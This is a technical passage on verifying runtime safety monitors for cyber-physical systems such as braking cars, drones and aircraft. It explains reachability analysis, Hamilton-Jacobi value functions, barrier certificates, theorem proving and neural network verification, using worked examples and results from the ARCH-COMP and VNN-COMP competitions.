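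Part-X also put the share at zero for a model of an F-16 with automatic ground collision avoidance, although four other entries in the comparison found crashes in all ten trials. Nobody has independently confirmed these crashes, because the organisers' checking software doesn't yet cover the F-16 model. For another requirement on the five cars, Part-X found violations in nine of ten trials and still put the share at zero. A zero from Part-X evidently means either that the share is too small to measure or that its statistical model of the scores is wrong, and a tester can't tell which from the number alone.

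A tester who lists every scenario before searching can draw stronger conclusions about those not yet tried. *Simulation Based Formal Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Nazaria, 2018) describes a method that generates and simulates every disturbance scenario a formal specification allows. Scenarios with the same beginning share the simulation of that part, and 64 machines finished a job in about 27 hours that would have taken one processor more than 200 days. While it runs, the method reports an omission probability, the chance that some scenario not yet simulated violates the requirement. That probability covers only the listed scenarios, so a monitor can pass all of them and still miss a danger that the specification leaves out.

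## Computing which states are safe with reachability analysis

Unlike simulation, which follows one run at a time, reachability analysis covers all runs of a model at once, so it can prove that none ends in a violation. It also gives testers a reference for judging a monitor. If the analysis shows that a violation can follow from a state even when the fallback takes over there, a monitor that reports "safe" in that state has missed an alarm. If the analysis rules out a violation, the monitor could have waited until that state to raise an alarm.

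### Following every run forward

The forward reachable set contains every state the system can get to from a given set of starting states. Suppose the state changes by the rule $x_{k+1} = f(x_k, w_k)$, where $f$ describes the vehicle together with its controller and $w_k$ is a disturbance from a known set $W$. One step turns the set $R_k$ into

$$R_{k+1} = \{\, f(x, w) : x \in R_k,\ w \in W \,\}.$$

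If none of these sets contains an unsafe state, no run violates the requirement. The exact sets soon become too complicated to compute. Nath, Yin and Chou (2025) call them intractable for nonlinear systems with neural network controllers in *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners via Certified Local Stabilization*. Tools therefore enclose each set in a simpler shape and compute the next set from that shape. The shape can include states the system cannot reach, and these are carried into later steps, so the error accumulates.

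The simplest enclosure is a box, which has a lower and an upper limit for each variable. Boxes work well for the braking car, because the most dangerous corner of the box (highest speed, smallest gap) is a state the car can be in, but they work badly for systems that oscillate. Suppose a cruise controller lets a car swing back and forth around its target distance from the car ahead, once every 6.3 seconds and without damping. At the start, the gap is within 1 m of the target and the speed within 1 m/s. On a plot of speed error against gap error, every run moves in a circle, so the square of starting states rotates. After an eighth of a turn, the square stands on its corner, and the smallest upright box around it is $\sqrt2$ times as wide. The next step rotates this larger box by another eighth of a turn, and the box around the result is wider by the same factor. After a full turn, the real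 set is back where it started, but the computed box extends $(\sqrt2)^8 = 16$ m to either side of the target gap. With a target gap of 10 m, the analysis would report a possible collision, even though no run strays more than 1.5 m from the target.

Zonotopes avoid this problem. A zonotope consists of a centre $c$ and a list of vectors $g_1, \dots, g_p$, called generators:

$$Z = \Big\{\, c + \sum_{i=1}^{p} \beta_i g_i \ :\ -1 \le \beta_i \le 1 \,\Big\}.$$

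A tool can rotate or stretch a zonotope exactly by rotating or stretching its centre and generators. But disturbances add new generators at every step, so tools merge some of them once the list gets too long, and merging enlarges the set. The yearly ARCH-COMP contest gives an idea of how much computing time greater precision takes. In the contest's report on linear systems, *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, Althoff, Carraro and colleagues (2026) describe a convoy of three vehicles that can lose radio contact at any time. The tool CORA proved a loose limit on the spacing in 8 seconds, keeping up to 400 generators per dimension. A stricter limit took 25 seconds and needed 800 generators per dimension and steps less than half as long.

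A polytope is a shape with flat faces, which a tool can store as a list of linear inequalities. Polytopes fit more tightly than boxes, and a tool can cut them exactly along a flat boundary where the system changes mode, which it generally cannot do with zonotopes. But the number of faces and corners grows quickly with the number of variables. Even a box has more than a million corners in 20 dimensions.

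For nonlinear systems, many tools replace the curved motion with a linear approximation and add a bound on the approximation error. Larger sets have larger error bounds, which make the next set larger still, so the sets can grow out of control. Geretti, Alexandre dit Sandretto and colleagues (2026) describe this for two coupled oscillators in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, the contest's report on nonlinear systems. The CORA team had to split the starting set into 13 parts and insert two artificial boundaries to shrink the set along the way. Splitting keeps each part small, but dividing each of six dimensions into four parts requires 4,096 separate analyses. Another remedy, which Nath and colleagues use, is to bound many steps as one long formula instead of drawing a new box after each step. This gives tighter sets but takes more computation.

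### Working backward from the violation

A monitor has to give a verdict in every state it may encounter, but a forward reachable set only shows whether a violation can follow from one set of starting states. The backward reachable set contains all the states from which a violation can follow, so computing it once gives the whole boundary between safe and dangerous states.

A state is usually defined as dangerous if, whatever the controller does, some disturbance leads to a violation. The remaining states form the largest possible safe set. This definition assumes the worst possible disturbance but the best possible control, because nearly every state would be dangerous if the controller were free to drive at the obstacle.

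A real fallback may not use the best possible control. To judge a monitor that works with a particular fallback, such as the gently braking one from the first section, the analyst should calculate the dangerous set using that fallback's actions instead of the best possible ones, which makes the set larger.

### The Hamilton-Jacobi value function

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes this boundary with a function that assigns a number to every state. Let $g(x)$ be the safety margin in state $x$, for example the gap to the obstacle, which is negative in a violation. The value function is the smallest margin along the run, under the best control against the worst disturbance:

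$$V(x) = \max_{u}\ \min_{w}\ \min_{t \ge 0}\ g(x_t),$$

where $x_t$ is the state after time $t$ on a run from $x$, $u$ stands for the controller's strategy and $w$ for the disturbance, which may react to the control. If $V(x)$ is zero or positive, some control strategy prevents the violation under every disturbance the model allows. If it is negative, none does. The size of the number matters too. A value of 3 means that the gap need never fall below 3 m. Li, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Safety Q-Filters via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Multiplicative Q-Networks*, define the function without a disturbance and with the opposite sign, so readers of this literature need to check which convention a paper uses.

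The smallest margin of a run is either the present margin or the smallest margin in the rest of the run. In discrete time this gives the equation

$$V(x) = \min\Big\{\, g(x),\ \max_{u} \min_{w} V\big(f(x,u,w)\big) \Big\},$$

where $u$ and $w$ now stand for a single action and a single disturbance. To solve it, a program starts with $V = g$ on a grid of states and applies the right-hand side again and again. After $k$ passes, $V$ is the smallest margin over the next $k$ steps. Take a car at 20 m/s that is already braking at 4 m/s². With one-second steps, the smallest safe gap is 18 m after the first pass, then 32, 42, 48 and 50 m. A sixth pass changes nothing, because the car stops after five seconds.

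Once the program has finished, engineers can use the same function for both halves of a safety filter. The monitor looks up $V$ for the current state and raises the alarm before it falls below zero. If it also knows which action $u$ the main controller is about to take, it can check whether

$$\min_{w} V\big(f(x,u,w)\big) \ge 0,$$

that is, whether the system will still be in the safe set after that action. Li and colleagues call the actions that pass such a test the safe control set. The fallback takes the action for which the left-hand side is largest. By the equation for $V$, at least one action passes the test in every state where $V$ is not negative, so a system that starts in the safe set and takes only actions that pass will stay there, provided the model is right.

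### The worst case for the braking car

The calculation in the first section assumed that the brakes always deliver 5 m/s². Suppose instead that they deliver anything between 4 and 6 m/s², depending on tyres, load and road, and that half a second still passes between the alarm and the moment the brakes bite. Weaker braking always leaves the car faster and closer to the obstacle, so the worst disturbance is 4 m/s² all the way. For a car that receives its alarm at gap $d$ and speed $v$, the value function is

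$$V(d, v) = d - 0.5\,v - \frac{v^2}{8}.$$

At 20 m/s it is zero at a gap of 10 + 50 = 60 m, compared with 50 m for nominal braking. The table shows what happens at three alarm distances if the main controller never brakes.

| Alarm at | Braking at 4 m/s² | Braking at 5 m/s² | Braking at 6 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 m | stops just at the obstacle | stops 10 m short | stops 17 m short |
| 50 m | hits it at 9 m/s | stops just at the obstacle | stops 7 m short |
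| 43 m | hits it at 12 m/s | hits it at 8 m/s | stops just at the obstacle |

A monitor that still reports "safe" at 55 m has missed an alarm by the worst-case standard, even though a car with average brakes would stop in time. A monitor that follows the worst-case boundary raises its alarm 10 m, or half a second, earlier than necessary on an average road. Engineers determine how conservative the boundary is when they choose the range of disturbances. If they include the wet road from the first section, the boundary moves out to 77 m, even on dry roads.

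The formula also assumes the car holds its speed during the half-second delay. If the main controller might accelerate the car at 2 m/s² until the brakes engage, the car could reach 21 m/s, and the boundary would be about 65 m.

This example can be solved with a formula because the car has only two variables and the worst disturbance is obvious, but most systems need the grid. With 100 grid points per dimension, two variables take 10,000 points, which any computer can handle. A drone's position and velocity are six variables, which need $100^6 = 10^{12}$ points. Storing the values at eight bytes each takes 8 terabytes, and every pass has to try combinations of control and disturbance at every point. A full quadrotor model has twelve variables and would need $10^{24}$ points. Many researchers therefore train a neural network to approximate the value function, but its errors can put unsafe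 states into the safe set.

A grid also introduces errors. If its points are 2 m apart, the program has to interpolate between them, and the interpolated boundary may lie slightly on the wrong side of the true one. To get a sound result, analysts have to bound this error and add the bound to the threshold.

### Barrier certificates

It is often enough to show that a system stays out of danger, without finding the exact boundary. A barrier certificate is a function $B$ of the state that proves this. Let $X_0$ be the set of starting states and $X_u$ the set of unsafe states, and let the state move according to $\dot x = f(x, w)$. The function must satisfy three conditions:

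1. $B(x) \le 0$ for every starting state $x$ in $X_0$.
2. $B(x) > 0$ for every unsafe state $x$ in $X_u$.
3. $\nabla B(x) \cdot f(x, w) \le 0$ for every state $x$ and every disturbance $w$ in $W$.

The left-hand side of the third condition is the rate at which $B$ changes as the system moves, so $B$ never increases. A run from a starting state to an unsafe state would have to raise $B$ from zero or less to above zero, which is impossible. This argument doesn't require simulating the system or solving the equations of motion, and it holds for unlimited time. Some versions require the third condition only where $B$ is zero, but with a strict inequality.

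For the car, once the brakes have engaged, $B(d, v) = v^2/8 - d$ works. If the starting states are those with a gap of at least $v^2/8$, then $B$ is zero or negative in all of them. Past the obstacle, where $d$ is negative, $B$ is positive. The gap shrinks at rate $v$ and the speed falls at rate $a$, so $B$ changes at the rate

$$\frac{v}{4}\,(-a) + v = v\Big(1 - \frac{a}{4}\Big),$$

which is never positive as long as the car brakes at 4 m/s² or more.

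The function $v^2/6 - d$ also satisfies the conditions if the starting states are limited to distances of at least $v^2/6$. But it puts the boundary at 67 m instead of 50 m, so a monitor built on it would be more conservative. A valid certificate may exclude many safe states. Failure to find a certificate doesn't prove that the system is unsafe, because a function of a different form might work.

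The usual way to find a certificate is to choose a polynomial with unknown coefficients and use an optimiser to search for coefficients that meet the conditions. Checking that a polynomial is never negative is hard, so the optimiser searches for a way to write it as a sum of squares, which cannot be negative. Geretti and colleagues report results for one such tool, PRoTECT. For a seven-variable model of enzyme activity, it took 4.4 seconds to find certificates that hold for unlimited time, although the task required only 20 time units. PRoTECT handles only polynomial motion without mode changes, so it could not be used on the contest's car model, which contains sines and cosines. Because of rounding errors in the solver, its certificate for the coupled oscillators satisfied the conditions only to within a tolerance of $10^{-7}$. Other researchers train neural networks as certificates and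 then have to verify them.

### Proving that a switching system is safe

A car with a monitor is a hybrid system because it combines continuous motion with decisions. A theorem prover can prove that such a system is safe by logical deduction. The prover KeYmaera X uses formulas of the form $p \rightarrow [\alpha]\,q$, which means that every execution of the program $\alpha$ from a state satisfying $p$ ends in a state satisfying $q$ (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016). The program can contain assignments, choices, differential equations and loops. In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, Jeannin and colleagues used such formulas to prove when an aircraft's collision avoidance advice is safe.

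Suppose the braking car's monitor checks the gap at least every half second, and the brakes now engage immediately. The program repeats two steps any number of times:

- **Decide.** If $d \ge v^2/8 + v/2$, the main controller may hold the speed or brake. Otherwise the car brakes.
- **Drive.** For at most half a second, the gap shrinks at rate $v$. The speed stays constant or falls at some rate $a$ between 4 and 6 m/s², but not below zero.

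The claim is that if $d \ge v^2/8$ at the start, then $d \ge 0$ after any number of repetitions. Nobody can check infinitely many repetitions one by one, so the proof uses an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that each repetition preserves. Here the invariant is $d \ge v^2/8$, which means the car can still stop.

The invariant holds at the start by assumption. If the main controller holds the speed, the gap shrinks by at most $v/2$ in half a second. The gap was at least $v^2/8 + v/2$ before, so at least $v^2/8$ remains. If the car brakes, $8d - v^2$ changes at the rate $-8v + 2av = 2v(a - 4)$, which is never negative, so $8d - v^2$ cannot fall below zero. Both choices preserve the invariant. Since $v^2/8$ is never negative, the invariant also implies $d \ge 0$, which completes the proof.

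At 20 m/s, the rule allows the main controller to hold its speed only at distances of 60 m or more. This is the same boundary as before, but now the half second is the time between checks. The proof covers every speed and unlimited time. With $b$ as the weakest braking and $T$ as the time between checks, the same steps prove the rule $d \ge v^2/(2b) + vT$ for all positive $b$ and $T$.

Finding the invariant is usually the hard part. The requirement $d \ge 0$ isn't an invariant, because a car 1 m from the obstacle at 20 m/s satisfies it and then crashes. EasyChair's *ARCH26* (2026) describes a contest whose theorem-proving category tests provers in three modes: without help, with hints from a person, and with a complete proof script that they only have to check.

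With the right invariant, a proof can be much faster than computing sets. One problem in the report by Geretti and colleagues is to show that the concentrations of three reacting substances have an almost constant sum for 40 time units, for three choices of the reaction rates. The three concentrations' rates of change add up to zero, so the sum is constant. KeYmaera X proved this in 0.2 seconds for all possible reaction rates. The four tools that compute sets took between 25 seconds and almost two hours for each choice of rates. No such simple invariant was available for the coupled oscillators. There, KeYmaera X took 54 million proof steps to cover 0.1 of the required seven time units, and only for a simplified version of the problem.

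### When the answer is "unknown"

No algorithm can decide for every hybrid system whether it ever reaches an unsafe state, because a hybrid system can simulate a computer. Its continuous variables can store numbers of any size, and its mode changes can act as the instructions of a program. If a mode called "halted" counts as unsafe, deciding whether the system is safe means deciding whether the program ever halts, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that for every program. No tool can therefore be both sound and complete, and a sound tool must return "unknown" or run forever on some systems.

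The analysis can also return "unknown" in simple cases. A car that gets its alarm at exactly 60 m and brakes at 4 m/s² stops right at the obstacle, so an enclosure that is even a millimetre too large overlaps the obstacle. More precise calculations narrow the band of unknown states around the boundary but may never remove it.

The verdict often depends on the tool and its settings. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026), the contest's report on systems with neural network controllers, gives results for four tools. The table shows the results for three of the tools on four problems.

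| Problem | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, 5 s | verified in 3.2 s | verified in 2.9 s | verified in 0.5 s |
| Double pendulum, 1 s | unknown after 5.6 s | verified in 67 s | verified in 825 s |
| Quadrotor, 5 s | verified in 33 s | verified in 3,466 s | unknown after 9.5 s |
| Spacecraft docking, 40 s | unknown after 95 s | no result | unknown after 7.5 s |

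CORA could not verify the double pendulum. CROWN-Reach verified it after splitting the starting set into 225 parts, and JuliaReach after splitting it into 72. Simulated runs of the docking spacecraft look stable, but CORA's reachable set grows out of control. JuliaReach could prove the requirement only after halving the range of starting speeds.

An analyst who gets "unknown" can split the starting set, shorten the time steps or look for a real violation. CORA's developers usually look for a violation first, by simulating random runs. If a run breaks the requirement, they recompute it with sets to check that rounding errors did not cause the violation. If no run breaks the requirement, they try to prove that it always holds.

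Cairoli and colleagues advise treating unknown states as unsafe. This is sensible for a monitor in operation, but in a test it can inflate the count of missed alarms. Suppose a tester checks 10,000 states, and the analysis proves 9,000 safe and 800 unsafe and leaves 200 unknown. The monitor reports "safe" in 12 of the unsafe states and 150 of the unknown ones. Labeling all the unknown states unsafe gives 162 missed alarms, but the true number could be anywhere from 12 to 162. Reporting that range is more accurate than reporting either number alone.

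Even a definite verdict depends on details of the model. In the contest's single pendulum problem, the neural network updates its command every 0.05 seconds, and three tools verified that the pendulum meets its requirement. The fourth, immrax, can only analyse a controller that updates its command continuously, and under that assumption the pendulum violated the requirement.

### What current tools can handle

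Reachability tools can analyse very large linear systems. In the report by Althoff and colleagues, CORA analysed a model of heat flow with 125,000 variables in 20 minutes, but no tool solved the version with a million variables. CORA also analysed a randomly generated system with 5,000 variables in 27 seconds. Its developers had not seen that system in advance, so they could not tune CORA for it.

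Switching between modes can make a system harder to analyze than having many variables does. One of the linear problems, with only four variables, models a spacecraft that approaches a station and may have to abort, after which it drifts without thrust. CORA took 11 seconds when the abort came at a known time, and 239 seconds when it could come at any moment within four hours. JuliaReach took about one second for the first version and had no result for the second. A monitor's alarm can trigger the fallback at any time, so the analysis has to cover every possible switching time.

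The nonlinear systems analyzed this way are smaller. The contest's car model has five variables and follows a planned path in traffic despite measurement errors and disturbances. Geretti and colleagues report that JuliaReach took 32 seconds to prove that the car avoids a collision, CORA took 152 and DynIbex took 573. But JuliaReach's proof covers only disturbances that stay constant throughout the run, because the tool cannot handle ones that vary over time. This restriction would not matter for the braking car, since constant weak braking is the worst case, but it might matter for steering, because a disturbance that alternates between left and right can build up a swing that a constant one cannot.

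The limits are even tighter when there is a neural network in the loop. Sasaki and colleagues note that none of the contest's networks has more than a thousand neurons or more than five hidden layers. Networks that process camera images are far larger.

### Reachability analysis during operation

A monitor could also run the analysis while the vehicle is moving. At each check, it would compute the forward reachable set for one more interval under the main controller and then for the fallback's manoeuvre until the vehicle stops. If the set touches an obstacle, the monitor switches to the fallback. The starting set is small because the vehicle has just measured its state, so the later sets grow less than in an analysis that covers every possible start.

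The difficulty with running this analysis during operation is the time it takes. In the cruise control problem, the tools took between 0.12 seconds (immrax, again assuming a continuous controller) and 3.2 seconds (CORA) to compute the reachable states for the next five seconds. These times were measured on the contest's server, and an on-board computer may be slower. At 20 m/s, a car covers 2.4 m in 0.12 seconds and 64 m in 3.2 seconds, and the monitor has to add that distance to its threshold. With the slower tool, the worst-case boundary increases from 60 m to 124 m. The quadrotor analysis took at least 33 seconds to cover five seconds of flight, which is too slow for use during operation.

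Some linear models can be analysed fast enough for runtime monitoring. JuliaReach analysed an 11-variable model of a car's powertrain over a two-second manoeuvre in about 6 milliseconds, though CORA took 10 seconds for the same problem.

The alternative is to do the slow computation in advance. If the system has few enough variables to store its value function on a grid, a monitor can look up values almost instantly. Nath and colleagues instead sample plans from a large motion planner and compute reachable sets for a small controller that follows each plan. They keep the plans whose sets stay clear of the obstacles, and the robot follows one of these in operation. The proof of safety holds only for the starting states and disturbances that the sets cover.

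## Verifying a monitor that is a neural network

Reachability analysis can show which states are dangerous, but not whether a learned monitor raises its alarm in them. A dangerous region contains infinitely many states, so testing a million of them leaves the rest unchecked. Neural network verifiers instead analyze the network's weights, and can establish its output across a whole region.

### The property to prove

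Let $m(x)$ be the monitor's output in state $x$. A positive value means "safe", and zero or less raises the alarm. Some of the monitors that Cairoli and colleagues describe predict a robustness value, so they already have this form. If $U$ is a region of states from which a violation follows, the property is

$$m(x) \le 0 \quad \text{for every } x \in U.$$

A verifier tries either to find a missed alarm, which is a state in $U$ with $m(x) > 0$, or to prove that there is none. A monitor that always raises the alarm would also pass this check, so engineers have to check for false alarms separately.

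Most verifiers need $U$ in the form of boxes or linear inequalities, but real unsafe regions are curved. At speed $v$, the braking car from the earlier sections needs a gap of $0.5v + v^2/10$. Between 19 and 20 m/s, the required gap rises from 45.6 m to 50 m. A box that covers every unsafe gap in that speed range must reach 50 m, so it also contains safe states, such as 49 m at 19 m/s. The monitor can pass verification only if it raises the alarm for those states too. Strips 0.1 m/s wide cut the excess to less than half a metre but take ten times as many queries.

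### How a verifier reaches its answer

Most verifiers target networks made of ReLU units. A ReLU passes on its input if the input is positive and outputs zero otherwise. Take the tiny network

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x-1), \qquad 0 \le x \le 2.$$

It rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1, so its true range is $[0,1]$. Suppose we want to prove that $f(x) > -0.5$.

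Interval arithmetic, the method that needs the least computation, passes a lower and an upper limit through the network. The first term lies in $[0,2]$. The second ReLU's input lies in $[-1,1]$, so its output lies in $[0,1]$. The difference therefore lies in $[0-1,\ 2-0] = [-1,2]$, which is too wide to prove the property. The lower limit of $-1$ would require $x$ to be 0 in the first term and 2 in the second, but interval arithmetic does not track that both terms depend on the same $x$.

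**Splitting.** The verifier can split the input range at $x = 1$ and treat each half separately. On the left half, the second ReLU outputs zero and $f$ lies in $[0,1]$. On the right half, the terms lie in $[1,2]$ and $[0,1]$, so $f$ lies in $[0,2]$. Both lower limits are above $-0.5$, which completes the proof. The upper limit of 2 on the right half is still too high, but a verifier that keeps $x$ as a symbol gets $x - (x-1) = 1$ exactly.

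**Linear relaxations.** Symbols work only while the verifier knows whether each ReLU is on or off. A unit whose input $z$ can have either sign, from $l < 0$ to $u > 0$, is unstable. The verifier encloses such a unit between two straight lines:

$$\alpha z \ \le\ \mathrm{ReLU}(z)\ \le\ \frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

In the example, $z = x-1$ lies in $[-1,1]$, so the upper line is $x/2$. Then $f(x) \ge x - x/2 = x/2 \ge 0$, which proves the property without a split. The lower line with $\alpha = 1$ gives $f(x) \le x - (x-1) = 1$, whereas $\alpha = 0$ would give an upper limit of 2. Because the bound depends on the slope, leading tools search for the best slope at each unit.

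Relaxations lose precision when several units are unstable. The function $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x-2)$ on $[0,3]$ also has the range $[0,1]$, but both of its units are unstable, and the best lower limit from these lines is $-1/3$. To prove that the output stays above $-0.1$, the verifier has to split the problem into cases. The output is $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1) \ge 0$ when the second unit is off and exactly 1 when it is on. Branch and bound repeats this process, bounding each case, discarding those it has proved, and splitting the rest.

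**Exact solvers.** A verifier can also hand the whole network to a general optimiser as a mixed-integer program. Each unstable unit gets a switch $\delta$ that is 0 or 1, and its output $y$ has to satisfy

$$y \ge 0, \quad y \ge z, \quad y \le u\,\delta, \quad y \le z - l\,(1-\delta).$$

With $\delta = 1$ these inequalities force $y = z$, and with $\delta = 0$ they force $y = 0$, so the program represents the network exactly. Given enough time, the solver finds a counterexample or proves that none exists. But a network with 300 unstable units has $2^{300}$ switch settings, about $10^{90}$, so the solver depends on good bounds to rule out nearly all of them without checking them individually.

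### Attack first, then prove

Modern tools look for a counterexample before they attempt a proof, because an attack takes little compute and, if it succeeds, no proof is needed. The usual attack, projected gradient descent, starts from a point in the region and moves it in small steps in the direction that raises $m$ fastest. If a step takes the point outside the region, the attack moves it back in.

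The yearly competition VNN-COMP compares such tools on shared problems and equal-cost hardware. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams, 16 regular sets of problems and 9 extended sets. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports 13 tools, 24 regular sets and 6 extended sets. The winner in both years, α,β-CROWN, combines linear relaxations with branch and bound on a graphics processor. In 2026 it solved 3,164 of the 3,373 regular problems, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples.

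SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, runs projected gradient descent, then tries linear relaxations, and stops if neither succeeds. It found 1,007 counterexamples, 85% of the winner's total, but only 544 proofs, 27% of the winner's total. Most violations in these problems are therefore easy to find, but proving that none exist is hard. Another entry, NNV, first simulates a fixed number of inputs, then computes a coarse over-approximation of the output set, then a finer one, and finally the exact set if time allows.

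The table shows how α,β-CROWN did on some of the 2026 problems.

| Problem | Parameters | Inputs | Proved | Counterexample | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of a drone controller | 275 | 6 | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| Safety certificates | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Taxiing controller with image generator | 203,000 | 4 | 59 | 1 | 0 |
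| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,000 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The number of parameters is a poor predictor of how hard a network is to verify. The tool proved all 18 properties of the largest network, but each concerns small changes to one photograph, in some cases to a single pixel. It failed to settle 77 problems on transformers about two thousand times smaller. The transformer problems exclude those that a basic method could prove, and the CIFAR-100 problems were filtered similarly, so the success rates aren't typical of such networks.

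Verifying a learned monitor that reads a few measured quantities, such as speed and distance, is similar to the problems in the upper half of the table. Current tools often give a definite answer for networks of that size and kind within seconds or minutes.

### Finding where a monitor may miss alarms

In *Assured Runtime Monitoring and Planning*, Yel, Carpenter and colleagues (2020) trained a neural network monitor to predict the result of a reachability analysis for drones. They then verified the network to find regions of its inputs where it may fail to raise a needed alarm. Knowing these regions is more useful to an engineer than a single verdict of "not proved".

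The braking car shows how to draw one. Suppose a small network has learned the alarm boundary for speeds from 10 to 30 m/s as

$$m(d,v) = d - 3.5\,v + 21.5 - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(v-20).$$

At 15 m/s the monitor raises the alarm at 31 m, a metre earlier than necessary. At 20 m/s it doesn't raise the alarm until 48.5 m, although the car needs 50 m to stop, and the car hits the obstacle at about 4 m/s. This failure could easily go unnoticed in an average over all speeds.

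The verifier divides the speeds into strips 0.1 m/s wide. In the strip that ends at 15 m/s, the unsafe gaps reach at most 30 m, and the network raises the alarm at every gap up to at least 30.65 m, so the strip passes. In the strip that ends at 20 m/s, the unsafe gaps reach 50 m, but the network may not raise the alarm until the gap has shrunk to 48.15 m, so the strip fails. The strips fail from 10 to 12.4 m/s, from 17.5 to 22.8 m/s and from 27.1 to 30 m/s. The network actually misses alarms only below about 11.8 m/s, between about 18.2 and 21.8 m/s, and above about 28.2 m/s, so the other failures are artefacts of the boxes.

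An engineer can search the suspect strips for real missed alarms or collect more training data there. A simpler repair is to raise every alarm earlier. Moving the network's threshold out by 2.1 m makes all strips from 10 to 30 m/s pass. An exact analysis would show that 1.5 m is enough, so the approximation makes the shift 0.6 m larger than necessary.

This check covers the network's output but assumes that the boundary $0.5v + v^2/10$ is correct. On a wet road, the car may need more distance to stop than the boundary allows, so it can crash even though the proof holds.

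### Certificates and safety value functions

Engineers can also train a network as a barrier certificate, the kind of function introduced in the previous section whose sign separates safe from unsafe states. Each condition in the definition becomes a search for an exception. For a certificate $B$, the verifier looks for

- a starting state with $B(x) > 0$,
- an unsafe state with $B(x) \le 0$,
- a state and a disturbance for which $B$ increases.

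If all three searches provably fail, $B$ is a valid certificate. The last search is the hardest because it involves the equations of motion as well as the network. The cersyve problem set, which supplied the safety certificates in the table, handles this by merging the certificate, the motion, the safety constraints and the control policy into one larger network that ordinary verifiers can process. Unlike most competition problems, which concern small neighbourhoods of given inputs, the cersyve problems cover the entire bounded state space.

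For each control task, cersyve includes one certificate from after initial training and another from after fine-tuning. In 2026, three tools solved all 12 problems, with six proofs and six counterexamples, under a combined time limit of about 18 minutes. Three others, including SuperSimple, found all six counterexamples but no proofs, so they could reject the faulty certificates but not confirm the valid ones.

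The drone problems in the table concern a related function, called a Lyapunov function, which proves that a system settles at its target. α,β-CROWN and one other tool solved all 80 problems, with an average time limit of about half a minute. PyRAT and NNV found some of the counterexamples but completed no proofs, although the network has only 275 parameters. The problems' designers replaced the drone's equations of motion with a small network trained to imitate them, so that ReLU verifiers could handle the problems. The results hold for that imitation, and someone would have to bound its error before the results applied to a drone.

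#### A filter that scores actions

The value function from the previous section gives a number for each state, so a filter needs a model of the motion to find out where an action leads. Li and colleagues train a network $Q(x,u)$ that scores the action $u$ in state $x$ directly. In their sign convention, an action is acceptable if $Q$ is zero or less. Let $h(x)$ be positive when the state violates the constraints, and let $f(x,u)$ be the next state. The verifier has to rule out two kinds of exception:

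$$Q(x,u) \le 0 \ \text{ and } \ h(x) > 0,$$

$$Q(x,u) \le 0 \ \text{ and } \ \min_{u'} Q\big(f(x,u),u'\big) > 0.$$

An exception of the first kind is an acceptable action in a state that already violates the constraints. An exception of the second kind is an acceptable action that leads to a state where no action is acceptable. If neither kind exists, a system that starts with an acceptable action always has another available and never violates the constraints.

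The minimum of $Q$ over all next actions is hard to verify, so Li and colleagues train a second small network, $\pi$, to propose a good next action, and check whether $Q$ is zero or less for that action. If it is, an acceptable action exists. If it isn't, there may still be an acceptable action that $\pi$ failed to find, so the method is sound but can reject a valid filter.

Their $Q$ network has one branch for the state and one for the action, each with two hidden layers of 32 units, for a total of 2,560 parameters. The network multiplies the branches' outputs together, which adds a quadratic equation to the mixed-integer program. They pass this program to the commercial solver Gurobi. When the solver returns a counterexample, they fine-tune the network on it and verify again.

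Fine-tuning raises $Q$ at each counterexample, which shrinks the set of acceptable actions. If the set becomes empty, neither search finds a counterexample and the verifier reports success, even though the filter rejects every action. This happened with an ordinary fully connected network of 6,144 parameters, whose verified safe set was empty in all four control tasks. The multiplicative network avoided this collapse, and its safe sets were 10% to 33% smaller after the final verification than just after fine-tuning.

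Part of that loss was necessary, because the networks had classified some hazardous states as safe before verification. But in the simplest task, where Li and colleagues could compute the true safe set, the verified set was smaller than the true one. They don't say how long the solver ran. They call the filter model-free because it needs no equations of motion when it runs, but both the proof and its validity depend on the function $f$.

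### What makes a network hard to verify

Splitting the input ranges works well when there are few inputs. Halving the ranges of five inputs gives 32 boxes, but halving those of the 3,072 values in a small colour image gives $2^{3072}$. For image networks, tools therefore split on ReLU units, and the number of unstable units matters more than the total number of units.

The Relusplitter competition problems demonstrate this. A program rewrites a network into another that computes the same function but has more unstable units, which makes the problem harder. On a mix of 120 original and rewritten problems, α,β-CROWN solved all of them, PyRAT solved 78% and SuperSimple solved 43%.

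Designers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this reduces its accuracy. Another set in the 2026 competition uses image classifiers trained to be provably robust to small changes in the image. For one pair of networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the wider network classified 85.4% of test images correctly and the narrower one 83.5%. But α,β-CROWN could prove that a correct result was robust for only 60.3% of images with the wider network, compared with 66.0% with the narrower one. It ran out of time on 14.3% and 6.6% of images respectively, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The wider network may be just as robust, but α,β-CROWN could not prove it within that limit.

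A proof about a vehicle's motion is harder than a proof about a single output because it has to pass through the network and the equations of motion at every time step. Running a 50-unit controller for 200 steps is comparable to a network of 10,000 units, and the error in the bounds can grow at each step. Nath and colleagues put the limit for networks in a closed loop at a few hundred neurons, while the proofs for a network with 138 million parameters pass through the network only once. For this reason, they keep their controller to at most 100 neurons and leave the planner, with its millions of neurons, outside the proof.

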